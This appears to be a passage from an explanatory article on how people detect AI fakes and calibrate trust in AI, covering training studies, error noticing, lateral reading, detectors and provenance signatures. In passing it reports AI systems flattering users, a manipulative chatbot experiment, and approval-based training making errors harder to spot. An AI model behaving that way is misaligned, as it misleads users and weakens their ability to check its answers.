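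Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how common fakes are, as it does for a bird rejecting eggs. If a lesson helps people catch 13 more of every 100 fakes but leads them to wrongly reject 4 more of every 100 real images, it improves their overall accuracy only when fakes make up more than about 24% of the images they see. For the game, after which people caught 9 more of every 100 fakes and rejected 8 more of every 100 real images, the threshold is about 47%.

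All these participants knew they were looking for fakes. Robbins (2025) points out in *Cognitive psychologist explains why AI images fool so many people* that people scrolling through a feed mostly take in the gist of a picture. They probably miss more fakes than the participants did. Liking an image may also mislead them. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports that people tend to credit art they like to human artists, whatever its source.

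### Learning from an AI's mistakes

Maynard lists five conditions under which people's usual vigilance should hold up against AI:

- Somebody has explicitly warned them that the system may be unreliable or may try to mislead them.
- They know the decision is important and think it through deliberately.
- They repeatedly see the system fail, and can tell that the failure was its own.
- They know the subject well.
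- They are comparing its answers with other sources.

The list comes from theory, and the experiments on labels only partly support its first condition. Warning people about a hidden motive protected them considerably, but warning them about flattery helped little.

Seeing a system make errors changes how much people rely on it, but not always in proportion to the errors. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster and would have done better to keep using it.

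General instruction can cause a similar overreaction. In a 2025 study by Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru, high school students worked on math puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Some of the students had first read a text explaining ChatGPT's limitations. The students followed the wrong suggestions about half the time, and reading the text did not significantly reduce this. But those who had read it ignored more of the correct suggestions.

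Feedback also needs to show people what to look for. In Geissler's first study, one group practised on a series of images and was told only whether each answer was right. That group then identified 60% of fakes, no better than the untrained group. The lesson with example pictures, by contrast, pointed out particular flaws, such as extra fingers.

People cannot learn from errors they don't notice. Suppose an AI system gets 10 of every 100 answers wrong and a user notices 6 of these errors. To that user, the system seems 94% accurate. If training on human approval makes the errors harder to spot, so that the user notices only 3, the system will seem 97% accurate even though it still gets 10 wrong. Users notice the fewest errors on subjects they know least about, so they may trust the system most on the subjects where they most need to check its answers.

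Developers could help by making an answer's wording reflect how likely it is to be right. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers, and that longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the explanations to express the model's confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Such wording gives people some of the information they would get from a person's hesitation, but only if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

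These experiments measured reliance on AI, so they do not show whether AI errors also make people trust each other less. In the DISARM experiment, interacting with a manipulative chatbot lowered people's trust in AI in general, including systems that had not manipulated them.

### Checking something harder to fake

People can also check an answer against other sources instead of judging it by its manner. Professional fact-checkers do this when they leave an unfamiliar website to look up what others say about it, which is called lateral reading. In 2022 Sam Wineburg and colleagues reported that six lessons in this method made American high school students better at judging online sources.

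Kevin Aslett and colleagues found in 2024 that searching online to check false news stories made people more likely to believe them, particularly when the search returned low-quality sources. AI makes it easy to repeat a claim across websites, but two sites that repeat the same AI-written claim are not independent evidence.

A track record is harder to fake than a trustworthy manner, because a source has to be right repeatedly to build one. In the trust game described earlier, knowing a partner's past behaviour removed most of the effect of the partner's face. But people often judge a source by whose side it is on. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined responses to an AI-generated recording of a Sudanese general that circulated in 2024. Only 10.3% of comments mentioned AI. Most people who rejected the recording did so because its message conflicted with their politics, and the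 same habit would lead them to reject a genuine recording they disliked.

AI systems can also do some of the checking. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that leading language models now recognise AI-written text about as well as specialised detectors do. Using these models avoids the flawed cues that human readers rely on, but readers who know that AI wrote a text still don't know whether it is true. Even a detector with a false-positive rate of only 1% would wrongly flag 100 of every 10,000 human-written texts.

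Provenance marks record where a file came from. In one common design, a camera or editing program calculates a short code from the file's contents and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if the file has been changed since it was signed. A forger can easily copy the look of a news photograph, but cannot produce a news agency's signature without its key. A photograph with a valid signature could still show a staged scene.

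A missing mark is much harder to interpret. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 images are fake and none of the fakes has a valid mark. If 5% of genuine images have one, an unmarked image has a 21% chance of being fake, barely more than the 20% for all images. If 90% of genuine images have one, the chance rises to 71%. Wider use of marks makes unmarked images more suspicious, including genuine ones from people with old cameras or from websites that strip the marks out.

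In 2023 Kevin Feng and colleagues showed 595 people social media posts with provenance information. The information often made them doubt deceptive images and videos, as intended, but when it was incomplete or invalid, they sometimes disbelieved honest ones too.

General suspicion also makes it easier for liars to deny true reports. Kaylyn Schiff and colleagues reported in 2024 that politicians could regain some support by dismissing true reports of a scandal as fake. This worked when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. Convincing AI video could make real footage easier to dismiss too, and a signed recording would then be harder to dismiss than an unsigned one.
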